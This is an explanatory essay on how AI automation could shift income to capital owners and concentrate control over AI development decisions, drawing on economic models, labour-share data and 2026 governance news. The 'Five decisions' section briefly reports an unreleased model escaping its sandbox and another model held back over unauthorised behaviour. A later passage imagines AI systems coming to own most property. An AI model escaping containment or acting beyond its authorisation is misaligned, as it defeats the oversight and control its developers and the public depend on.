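# How automation could concentrate economic power over AI development decisions

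## What is the claim, and which decisions are at stake?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good deal of paid work. Economists have mostly studied what this means for wages and jobs, but some of them, along with AI governance researchers, have also asked whether it could concentrate power. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres, a smaller group may also come to decide how companies build AI, whom they let use it and what they train it to value.

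The argument for expecting this has four links:

1. Automation moves income to owners. Companies give AI the tasks that workers used to do, and money that went into wages goes to whoever owns the machines and the software.
2. A few firms and people collect most of that income, because few can afford to build the most capable systems and everyone else has to buy from them.
3. Workers and voters lose the means to push back. A strike does little harm to a firm that can run without its staff, and a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to anyone else.
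4. The people who still have a say set AI's direction by their own values.

### Four terms from economics

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 and pays out 60 in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then helps to double its income to 200 while wages rise to 80, workers are a third better off, but the labour share falls to 40 per cent.

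In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. A programmer who earns $130,000 but would stay in her job for $100,000 receives a rent of $30,000. A company without serious rivals can also collect a rent by charging more than it needs to stay in business.

An outside option is what a party to a bargain gets if there is no deal. An employee has more bargaining power with another job offer, and an employer has more if software could do the work.

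Control rights are the power to choose a company's directors and decide what the company does. They differ from cash-flow rights, which are a claim on its profits. The two often go together, but a founder can be entitled to a tenth of the profits and hold more than half of the votes. The distinction matters here because the first two links are about money and the fourth is about control, which money does not automatically bring.

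### Where the argument comes from

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gave the first three links the form they usually take. He thought that researchers had given too much weight to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. He argued that AI that copies what people already do makes them replaceable, and they lose "economic and political bargaining power". If AI instead extends what people can do, which he calls augmentation, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help to produce.

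Brynjolfsson grants that full automation need not cause poverty, because the economy could share its output widely. But he worries that people who live on that shared output would have nothing to withhold if the owners of the technology later changed their minds. The trap is a stable state in which people without power have no way to improve their position. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed to open markets and compensate the losers, but once the winners had gained power, they reneged on the compensation.

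In part of the essay, Brynjolfsson argues that businesses have had to spread decisions around because most economically useful knowledge sat in human heads, where no single person could hold more than a fraction of it and no buyer could take it away from its holder. Once the same knowledge is in a machine, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it. He ties this to the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no contract can provide for everything. Whoever controls an asset the business needs has more bargaining power over whatever the contract leaves open, and so gets more income and "a voice in decision-making". An experienced engineer's know-how gives her this power as long as nobody can put it into a model.

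He also thought the incentives favoured replacing workers too strongly. Researchers like a goal they know is achievable, managers like to cut their largest cost, and lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He wanted to correct those incentives, and explicitly did not want to slow the technology down.

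The essay *The Turing Trap* argues from theory and history. It does not estimate how much political influence workers lose when the labour share falls by, say, five points, and it has little on who decides what a model values. Other writers have addressed that gap. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied why the market for large models might end up with few sellers, and Maximilian Kasy asked who sets the objectives that AI systems pursue. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the reasoning to its extreme, arguing that once AI is used throughout the economy, government and the armed forces, the people who chose its goals will have settled much of the future for everyone else. Brynjolfsson has moved in the same direction, writing in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025* (2026) that the most important question about AI by 2050 will be "who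 gets to decide what it does".

Prominent figures now share the worry about replacement. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised with Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans" (quoted in Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement claims much less than the four-link chain, and signing it does not commit anyone to links two, three or four.

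### Where the chain can break

Each link can fail while the others hold. The first has failed for long stretches of history. Brynjolfsson says median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820 because most new technology made workers more productive instead of redundant. Even outright replacement might not hurt workers as a group. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that falling prices and the remaining bottlenecks could leave workers better off, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

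Owners as a class could gain without power concentrating in a small group. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, lists several ways this could happen. Cheaper methods might let many more companies catch up with the leaders, or strong competition might keep making better models available to everyone. Economic power is also fairly dispersed today, since no company yet earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's output.

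The third link is open to doubt because people don't need a job to vote. 80,000 Hours expects electorates, the press and civil society to try hard to keep their power, provided they can tell what is going on. But governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented workers pay more tax, and automation could remove that motive. The political scientists' paper *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) also connects AI's enormous need for capital to a stronger interest among technology companies in regulatory capture, or bending regulators to the industry's purposes, though having that interest doesn't mean they will succeed.

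On the fourth link, the remaining deciders may disagree. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Owners also can't be sure of getting their values into a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should act, concedes that Claude's behaviour may depart from the ideals it sets out.

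A chain of this kind is weaker than it seems. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and each link can hold to varying degrees.

The fourth link can hold without the first three. A handful of companies already make the most important decisions about AI while most adults still earn their living by working, so the existence of those companies is poor evidence for the chain. For the claim to hold, automation would have to narrow that group further or leave everyone else without the means to change the arrangement.

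### Two claims that sound similar

Automation can shift income to owners without causing mass unemployment, which many people take the claim to predict. In the invented country above, everyone kept a job and got a raise, yet owners' share of national income rose from 40 to 60 per cent. The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but an employment gap for young workers that had widened to 19 per cent. Individual firms have made deep cuts. Jack Dorsey's company Block announced in February that it would go from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools, according to AI Frontiers. For the argument about power, whether the workers who lose those jobs find new ones matters less than the terms on which they find them and who keeps the wages Block no longer pays.

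The other related concern is that somebody will use AI to seize a state by force, for instance with military systems that are secretly loyal to one person. 80,000 Hours distinguishes such power grabs from what it calls economic forces, although it expects each to make the other easier. Both concerns rest on the observation that powerful people have always needed the cooperation of others. Askell and colleagues write that a coup requires "many hands", such as soldiers and officials who might refuse, and they want Claude to refuse as well, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

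The economic route involves no such moment of refusal. Askell and colleagues list building better products and forming voluntary alliances among the signs of a fair process, and a company could complete all four links of the chain in just these ways. They also ask whether the resulting power is still accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and the economic argument calls that accountability into question.

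### Five decisions and who takes them

The decisions at stake belong mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

The first decision is what to train. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's management paused its frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company has since proposed a stricter routine in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

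Employees then write a specification of how the model should behave, and the company has the last word on it. Anthropic published its current specification, Claude's constitution, in January 2026, with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. Where the company, its business customers and individual users want different things from Claude on safety, Anthropic's official processes "get the final say". Customers who build products on Claude may change some defaults, including its even-handedness on political topics, and government regulation influences the company from outside. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives precedence to OpenAI, then developers, then users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of the Model Spec's three goals, so commercial survival is openly among the considerations.

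Access and price are ordinary business decisions, and managers can change them overnight. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier in September 2026 because use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity. Customers have no vote on such a step, and being able to switch to a competitor helps them only while there are good competitors.

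It is harder for any one company to decide how fast to proceed, since each watches the others. Altman told his staff in the same month that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival developers, but Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult to reach. A government could impose a pace, but President Trump promised on September 29 that his government would not.

Developers also decide which risks are acceptable. A day before Trump's promise, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI also sets that bar, and under its *Preparedness Framework* an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards,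 the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The following sections refer to this decision about risk and the wording of the behaviour specification as alignment choices, meaning which goals and limits a developer trains a model to follow and how much risk of failure it accepts.

Investors have no role in that procedure, but they have indirect influence through control rights. Shareholders with votes elect directors, and directors appoint the people who decide about models.

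Governments have a formal but so far limited role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. At the US federal level, Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up committees of their own boards to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

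## How does automation move income from workers to owners?

Economists mostly use a task model to study how automation moves income from workers to owners. In this model, an economy produces its output by completing many tasks, such as welding a car door, checking an invoice or answering a customer. Firms assign each task to workers or to capital (here, machines and software), whichever does it more cheaply. Automation begins when someone invents a machine for a task that only people could do before.

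A clerk who earns $27 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs her employer $2.70 per invoice. If software checks an invoice for $2.50, the firm switches and pays the software's owner instead of her.

The clerk and others like her now compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. A productivity effect works against this displacement effect. Cheaper invoicing makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them and firms need more of the work that people still do.

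Technology also creates work that nobody did before, and this new-task effect can be large over long periods. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent did two centuries later. Factories and then offices employed the rest, mostly in jobs that did not exist in 1810.

### When do wages rise?

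In the simplest case, people spend the same amount on every task, whatever its price. Labour's share of income then equals the share of tasks that workers still do, and the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers do 60 per cent of the tasks, so they earn 60. Automation then cuts their share of tasks to 45 per cent. If output grows by a fifth, to 120, workers earn 54 and are worse off. If it grows by half, they earn 67.5 and are better off. They break even if output grows by a third, to 133. They then still earn 60, while owners' income has risen from 40 to 73.

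If new tasks for workers bring labour's share of income back up to 50 per cent, output has to grow by only a fifth to keep wages steady. Whether it grows enough depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace, because a machine that costs only slightly less than a clerk takes over her task but adds almost nothing to output.

In the real economy, when one task can't easily replace another, people spend a smaller part of their income on the tasks that machines have made cheaper. Labour's share of income then falls by less than its share of tasks.

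### The loss of well-paid jobs

The clerk's $27 may be more than she could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent, and *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model. A rent may come from bargaining, a licensing rule, custom, or an employer's decision to pay extra for effort. Whatever its source, it gives the employer a stronger incentive to automate the worker's tasks.

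Say the clerk's next-best job pays $20. Replacing her with software frees labour worth $2 per invoice but uses $2.50 of resources. The firm saves 20 cents on each invoice, while the economy loses 50 cents. Firms therefore automate some tasks that a planner would leave to people, and the displaced workers move to jobs that pay less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this rent dissipation.

They looked for it in US data from 1980 to 2016. They first compared pay changes at each point of the wage distribution within detailed demographic groups. If automation destroys the jobs with rents, the better-paid members of an exposed group should lose most, and the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They then tried to measure the rents directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, the wages people lost after a layoff, and quit rates, since people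 seldom leave a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere. Groups more exposed to automation had moved further out of high-rent jobs. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere, like the clerk's $27 compared with $20.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain, leaving between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent.

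These numbers are evidence against the expectation that the productivity effect will protect wages. But they describe robots and office software, and AI may save far more per task. They also measure gaps between groups of workers, so they don't show how much income went to owners. Finally, the model treats each job's rent as fixed, although some employers and unions would presumably renegotiate pay before the work is lost.

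### If AI could do every job

Restrepo has also followed the task model to its limit. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, he assumes transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most or all economically valuable work. He calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defines it as knowing how to reproduce any job with a finite amount of computation. He also assumes that the supply of computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, as he discloses in both papers.)

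He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level without holding back growth. He thinks this might include hospitality, the arts and even judging court cases.

Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. For example, if only people produced energy, its supply would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and its price would rise until producing it with compute became profitable. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because enough people already do it cheaply.

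Wages don't fall to zero in this economy, because compute is scarce and employing a worker saves some of it. If reproducing an hour of an accountant's work takes compute that could earn $40 elsewhere, her hour is worth $40. She can't charge more, because her clients would switch to the machine. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, so nobody replaces them.

Output then becomes the sum of compute and human work, with human work measured by the compute it saves. At 100 units each, labour gets half of all income. If compute grows to 900 units while human work stays at 100, labour gets a tenth, and at 9,900 it gets a hundredth, even though no worker's pay has fallen. Labour's share approaches zero as compute keeps growing.

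By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the computers in the economy at about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform nearly 10²⁶ operations a second, so computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match them. Algorithms that need less computation than a brain would make this happen sooner. He cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴, at which labour's share would be too small to measure.

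Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as they always did, they would earn their old wages, so a competitive economy outside the zone has to pay at least as much to keep them. The proof covers workers as a group, so wages for particular skills could still fall sharply. It also fails if workers in the zone need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

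In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and wages can keep growing. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent, wages would rise by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. Workers' pay would double roughly every seven years, but their share of income would shrink towards zero.

How disruptive the transition is for workers depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, a whole occupation can lose its wage premium as soon as someone finds the right one. In September 2026, OpenAI turned away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers because it lacked computing capacity, which looks more like the first case.

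### Would today's workers gain?

In their published reply to Restrepo, *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian object that he compares full automation with none at all, while people now work in a partly automated economy and already enjoy some of the gains. They doubt that moving from partial to full automation would benefit these people, because wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

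They also question the assumption behind Restrepo's wage guarantee, that competitive markets pay every worker what her work adds to output. If the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, they might change the rules so that this no longer held. I think this is the most important point in the exchange for the argument about power, because it makes a favourable result in the first link depend on the third.

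Thompson and his co-authors also doubt that compute will grow steadily. Annual improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit output, however much compute there is. But some of their evidence supports Restrepo. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Thompson and his co-authors also show that Restrepo's main results hold even if AI can't do every job, as long as it can do enough of them for output to keep growing.

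### How easily capital replaces labour

At the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. They think the claim was wrong about the past, but that AI will probably make it true.

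The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, extra capital is of little use without more workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. The return on capital then falls faster than the amount of capital grows, so capital's share of income falls. Capital's share rises when the elasticity is above 1, because new capital stays useful as it accumulates.

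In the standard formula, doubling capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by 2^((σ−1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity. The table starts from a capital share of 40 per cent and holds technology and the number of workers constant.

| Elasticity | Capital's share after doubling | Change in output | Change in average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30% | +27% | +49% |
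| 1.0 | 40% | +32% | +32% |
| 1.5 | 46% | +35% | +22% |

Wages rise in every row of the table. With an elasticity of 1.5, however, owners take most of the gain, and ten successive doublings would raise their share of income to 87 per cent.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States (the elasticity of substitution between them is low). They accept this finding but argue that robots able to build and run other robots would remove the shortage of workers that kept the elasticity low. Estimates from an economy without such robots can't confirm or refute this argument.

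Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines could make every product or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but Trammell and Patel worry about who owns the capital. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. Many AI companies are also still private, which keeps small investors out while the companies grow fastest. Trammell and Patel propose a global progressive tax on capital as a remedy, which is a separate dispute.

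### Three objections to the endpoint

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but denies that the share would necessarily rise to 100 per cent. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep accumulating for ever, and investors will only let it do so while the return exceeds their impatience plus depreciation. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's chips are better. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent, however many machines there already are. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

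This also challenges Restrepo, who simply assumes that compute keeps growing. In his limiting economy, an extra unit of compute always adds the same amount of output, so investment either always clears Albrecht's hurdle or never does, and nobody knows which. The argument about power doesn't depend on the answer, because owners who received 70 per cent of national income would already have far more to spend on influence than they do today.

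Ben Thompson questions in Stratechery whether it matters who owns the robots if they can supply everything. It matters for control, because a person who lives well off someone else's robots is in the position that Brynjolfsson called a trap. Thompson's stronger objection is that people value human work because a human did it. If they always spent a fifth of their income on live performance, handmade things and each other's company, labour's share of income could never fall below a fifth. Trammell and Patel's case needs most people to accept the machine-made version once the human one becomes expensive, which they may well do for tax returns but not for weddings.

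In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he disputes the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will stay in control of far more capable machines, keep owning the capital, and be able to rely on courts to protect property on any scale. Mowshowitz expects none of this to last. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and end up with most of it. Automation would then still take income from workers, but it wouldn't give today's owners lasting power. His objection applies to a world of superhuman AI and is much weaker for the next few years, while companies and courts work roughly as they do now.

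### Can a smaller share mean higher pay?

David Autor, an MIT economist, and B. N. Kausik argue that it usually does. Their 2026 paper, *Resolving the automation paradox*, starts from the same identity as the worked case above, in which the wage equals labour's share times output per worker. A lower share cuts the wage directly but may also raise it through higher output. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker.

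They then fitted a standard production function to data from the United States and eleven other industrial countries. Labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that the falling share contributed about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They get these results with elasticities below 1 (0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together) because they treat automation as a change in the technology itself, not just as more capital.

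The size of Autor and Kausik's estimated effect is hard to believe. They estimate that US wages rise by 2.4 per cent when labour's share of income falls by 1 per cent (from 60 to 59.4, for example). That would require the same capital and workers to produce about 3.4 per cent more. By comparison, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute cost savings of 3 per cent to all automation over 36 years, before subtracting the losses from rents. Autor and Kausik's formula also includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the units used to measure capital.

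Autor and Kausik say that their result fails if rent extraction or market power caused the fall in labour's share, because owners would then be taking a larger share of income without increasing the total. They also warn that a falling labour share concentrates wealth, and compare the danger to that of oil states, where a few people often control both the income and the government. So even if they are right about wages, the first step of the argument, that automation moves income from workers to owners, still holds.

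### Where labour's share stands in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 per cent. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8 per cent.

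The decline continued into the third quarter. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent and labour costs per unit of output fell. Labour's share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, a drop of just under one percentage point.

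A broader Commerce Department measure counts pay and benefits across the whole economy, including government. These made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

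Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before generative AI. Labour's share of nonfarm business income was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Economists have blamed weaker unions, globalisation, an ageing workforce, earlier automation and the growth of superstar firms, which sell a great deal with few workers. AI may have caused some of the last one to four percentage points of the decline, though its effect could be larger if something else was raising labour's share at the same time.

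Commentators disagree about what caused even those few points. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, held AI adoption at least partly responsible. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the gains as partly a recovery from the slump that followed the 2022 hiring surge. If companies raised prices faster than pay, that would also have lowered the labour share and raised profits, even without automation.

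Employment figures don't yet show large-scale replacement of workers. Hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter, even as labour's share fell. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's finding of a 19 per cent employment gap among the young is more worrying, but young workers earn a small part of the national wage bill, so losses confined to them would barely change labour's share. To attribute more of the fall to AI, economists would need to show that labour's share has fallen more in the firms and industries that use AI most, which national totals can't show.

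## Why might a few AI companies take most of the gains?

A few AI companies can take most of the gains only if they can charge far more than their costs for years. Otherwise, automation could move income from workers to owners without making any small group of owners powerful. Thousands of firms might each save a little on wages, and competition might then force them to pass the savings on to customers.

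### Small differences and large rewards

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers in many professions earn so much more than those just below them, when most of the audience can hardly tell them apart. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) explains his answer, which depends on two conditions. First, lesser talent has to be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre singers don't make up for one great one. Second, technology has to let one seller serve everybody. The phonograph, for example, let people listen to Enrico Caruso instead of the best singer in town.

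Suppose a million people would pay $10 for a recording by the best singer and $9.50 for one by the runner-up, and copies cost almost nothing to make. Even if the runner-up cuts her price to nearly zero, the best singer can charge just under 50 cents and still sell to everyone. He earns almost $500,000 and she earns nothing, although he is only about 5 per cent better. If she had never recorded anything, he could have charged $10 and earned $10 million. He gets the whole market in both cases, but his income depends on how far ahead of her he is. Much of the dispute about AI companies concerns how large the leader's advantage is and how long it lasts.

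High pay at the top doesn't prove a monopoly. Clement also describes work by the economists Boldrin and Levine, who showed that superstars can emerge under perfect competition. In their model, cheaper copying raises every performer's pay at first, and only later crowds out the weaker performers.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to companies. If globalisation or new technology favours the most productive firms in each industry, sales move towards them. These firms make high profits and spend a small part of their income on staff, so labour's share of the industry's income falls.

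Suppose superstar firms pay 40 per cent of their income to workers and all other firms pay 70 per cent. If the superstars' market share grows from 20 to 50 per cent, the industry's labour share falls from 64 per cent (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70) to 55 per cent, even though no firm has automated any tasks or changed the share it pays workers.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* tests this using records of individual firms from the US Economic Census, from 1982 onwards, and from international sources. Autor and colleagues found that sales had become more concentrated, and that the labour share had fallen most in the industries where concentration rose most. As they had predicted, most of the decline came from sales moving towards firms with lower labour shares, while the average firm's labour share changed much less. The pattern also appeared outside the United States. Productivity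 grew faster in the industries that were concentrating, which suggests that many of the firms that gained sales did so by being better at their work.

Higher sales, higher profits and a lower labour share don't establish how a firm grew, because a firm that buys up its rivals can also end up with all three. National figures can also be misleading. When a large chain opens in a town with one shop, national concentration rises, but the town's residents have more choice.

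Economists also disagree about whether firms' markups, the gap between price and cost, have risen widely. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2025), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, re-examined an influential estimate that they had risen widely. They found that the estimate depended on an undisclosed decision to drop 27 per cent of the available observations. In the full data, finance and insurance firms accounted for almost all of the increase. This weakens the view that companies in general have gained market power more than it weakens the theory of Autor and colleagues, who expect the typical firm's markup to change little. But if the rise is mostly confined to finance and insurance, there is less of an increase in other industries for their theory of superstar firms to explain.

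### Why the market for AI models might tip

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) found that large AI models meet Rosen's second condition, because training a model costs far more than each use of it. The computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. A year later, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) of output from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. A single model can also correct an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

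Spending on computation to train the leading systems also roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose customers pay developers $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying competitive costs each developer $2 billion a year. The market could then support six developers. If the cost of staying competitive tripled while the $12 billion margin doubled, it could support only four. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, and the answer largely determines how many developers survive.

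Newcomers also need computing power, data and skilled people, and established companies have secured much of all three. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most developers use. Large technology companies own emails, videos and search records that others can't get, and 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a new company has to pay extra to recruit them.

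Korinek and Vipra worry most about market tipping, in which one or two companies come to dominate a market that had several competitors. In the early 2000s, many digital platforms spent years competing fiercely and losing a lot of money, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly rents. AI lacks one cause of tipping, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But users are slow to switch, and AI also has a feedback loop. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead, provided that progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

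A company can also gain an advantage by operating at several levels of the industry. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into Gmail. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a company that rents out computing power could favour its own models over those of its customers. Korinek and Vipra take the risk seriously but add that integration can lower prices, because a customer no longer pays a separate markup at each level.

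When Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, the market showed no sign of having tipped towards a few companies. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original version of GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra were therefore forecasting what might happen once investors tire of losses.

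### What a single seller could charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) analyzes how an AI monopoly would affect everyone else. It treats AI as an input that a country imports, like oil, though the model also roughly fits a domestic AI company whose profits don't circulate widely. In the model, when firms in one sector adopt AI, they stop employing less-skilled workers, who move into the rest of the economy and push down wages there.

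The seller can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for being a customer. The clerk in the previous section costs her employer $2.70 per invoice. Once other firms have replaced their clerks, wages fall, and checking an invoice by hand might cost only $2.40. A seller without rivals can charge up to $2.40, because above that price a firm would do better to hire a clerk. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier and show that a monopolist typically sets its prices there. The firm then saves 30 cents per invoice, but only because wages have fallen, and the seller keeps everything the software itself saves.

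If the seller adds an access fee, it has to accept a lower usage fee:

highest usage fee = m × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(e − 1)) − s

Here m is the cost per unit without AI, s is the part of m spent on skilled work that the firm needs with or without AI, F is the firm's other fixed costs, φ is the access fee, and e measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. If m is $4.00, with $1.60 for skilled work and $2.40 for clerks' work, and e is 3, the highest usage fee is $2.40 without an access fee and about $2.00 with an access fee equal to 23 per cent of the firm's other fixed costs. With that access fee, the same total spending also supports 19 per cent fewer firms, so customers have less variety.

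The example also shows why regulating only one of the fees would not be enough. If a government capped the usage fee at $2.00, the seller could add the access fee and recover much of the lost revenue.

Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" that displaced workers can suffer. They first lose their jobs to cheap AI, and their wages fall. If the seller then raises the price of AI slightly, goods become more expensive but firms don't rehire people, because firms in this model use AI for either all of the work or none of it. If a clerk's pay has fallen from $27 an hour to $24 and prices then rise by 5 per cent, an hour's pay buys what about $23 bought before.

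The second harm doesn't always follow. A higher fee shrinks the sector that uses AI, and some of its skilled workers move to other sectors. If employers in those sectors need skilled and less-skilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, the clerk may benefit from their arrival. The result also depends on having a single seller. If a rival offered to check invoices for 50 cents, the fee could not rise above that, whatever clerks earned.

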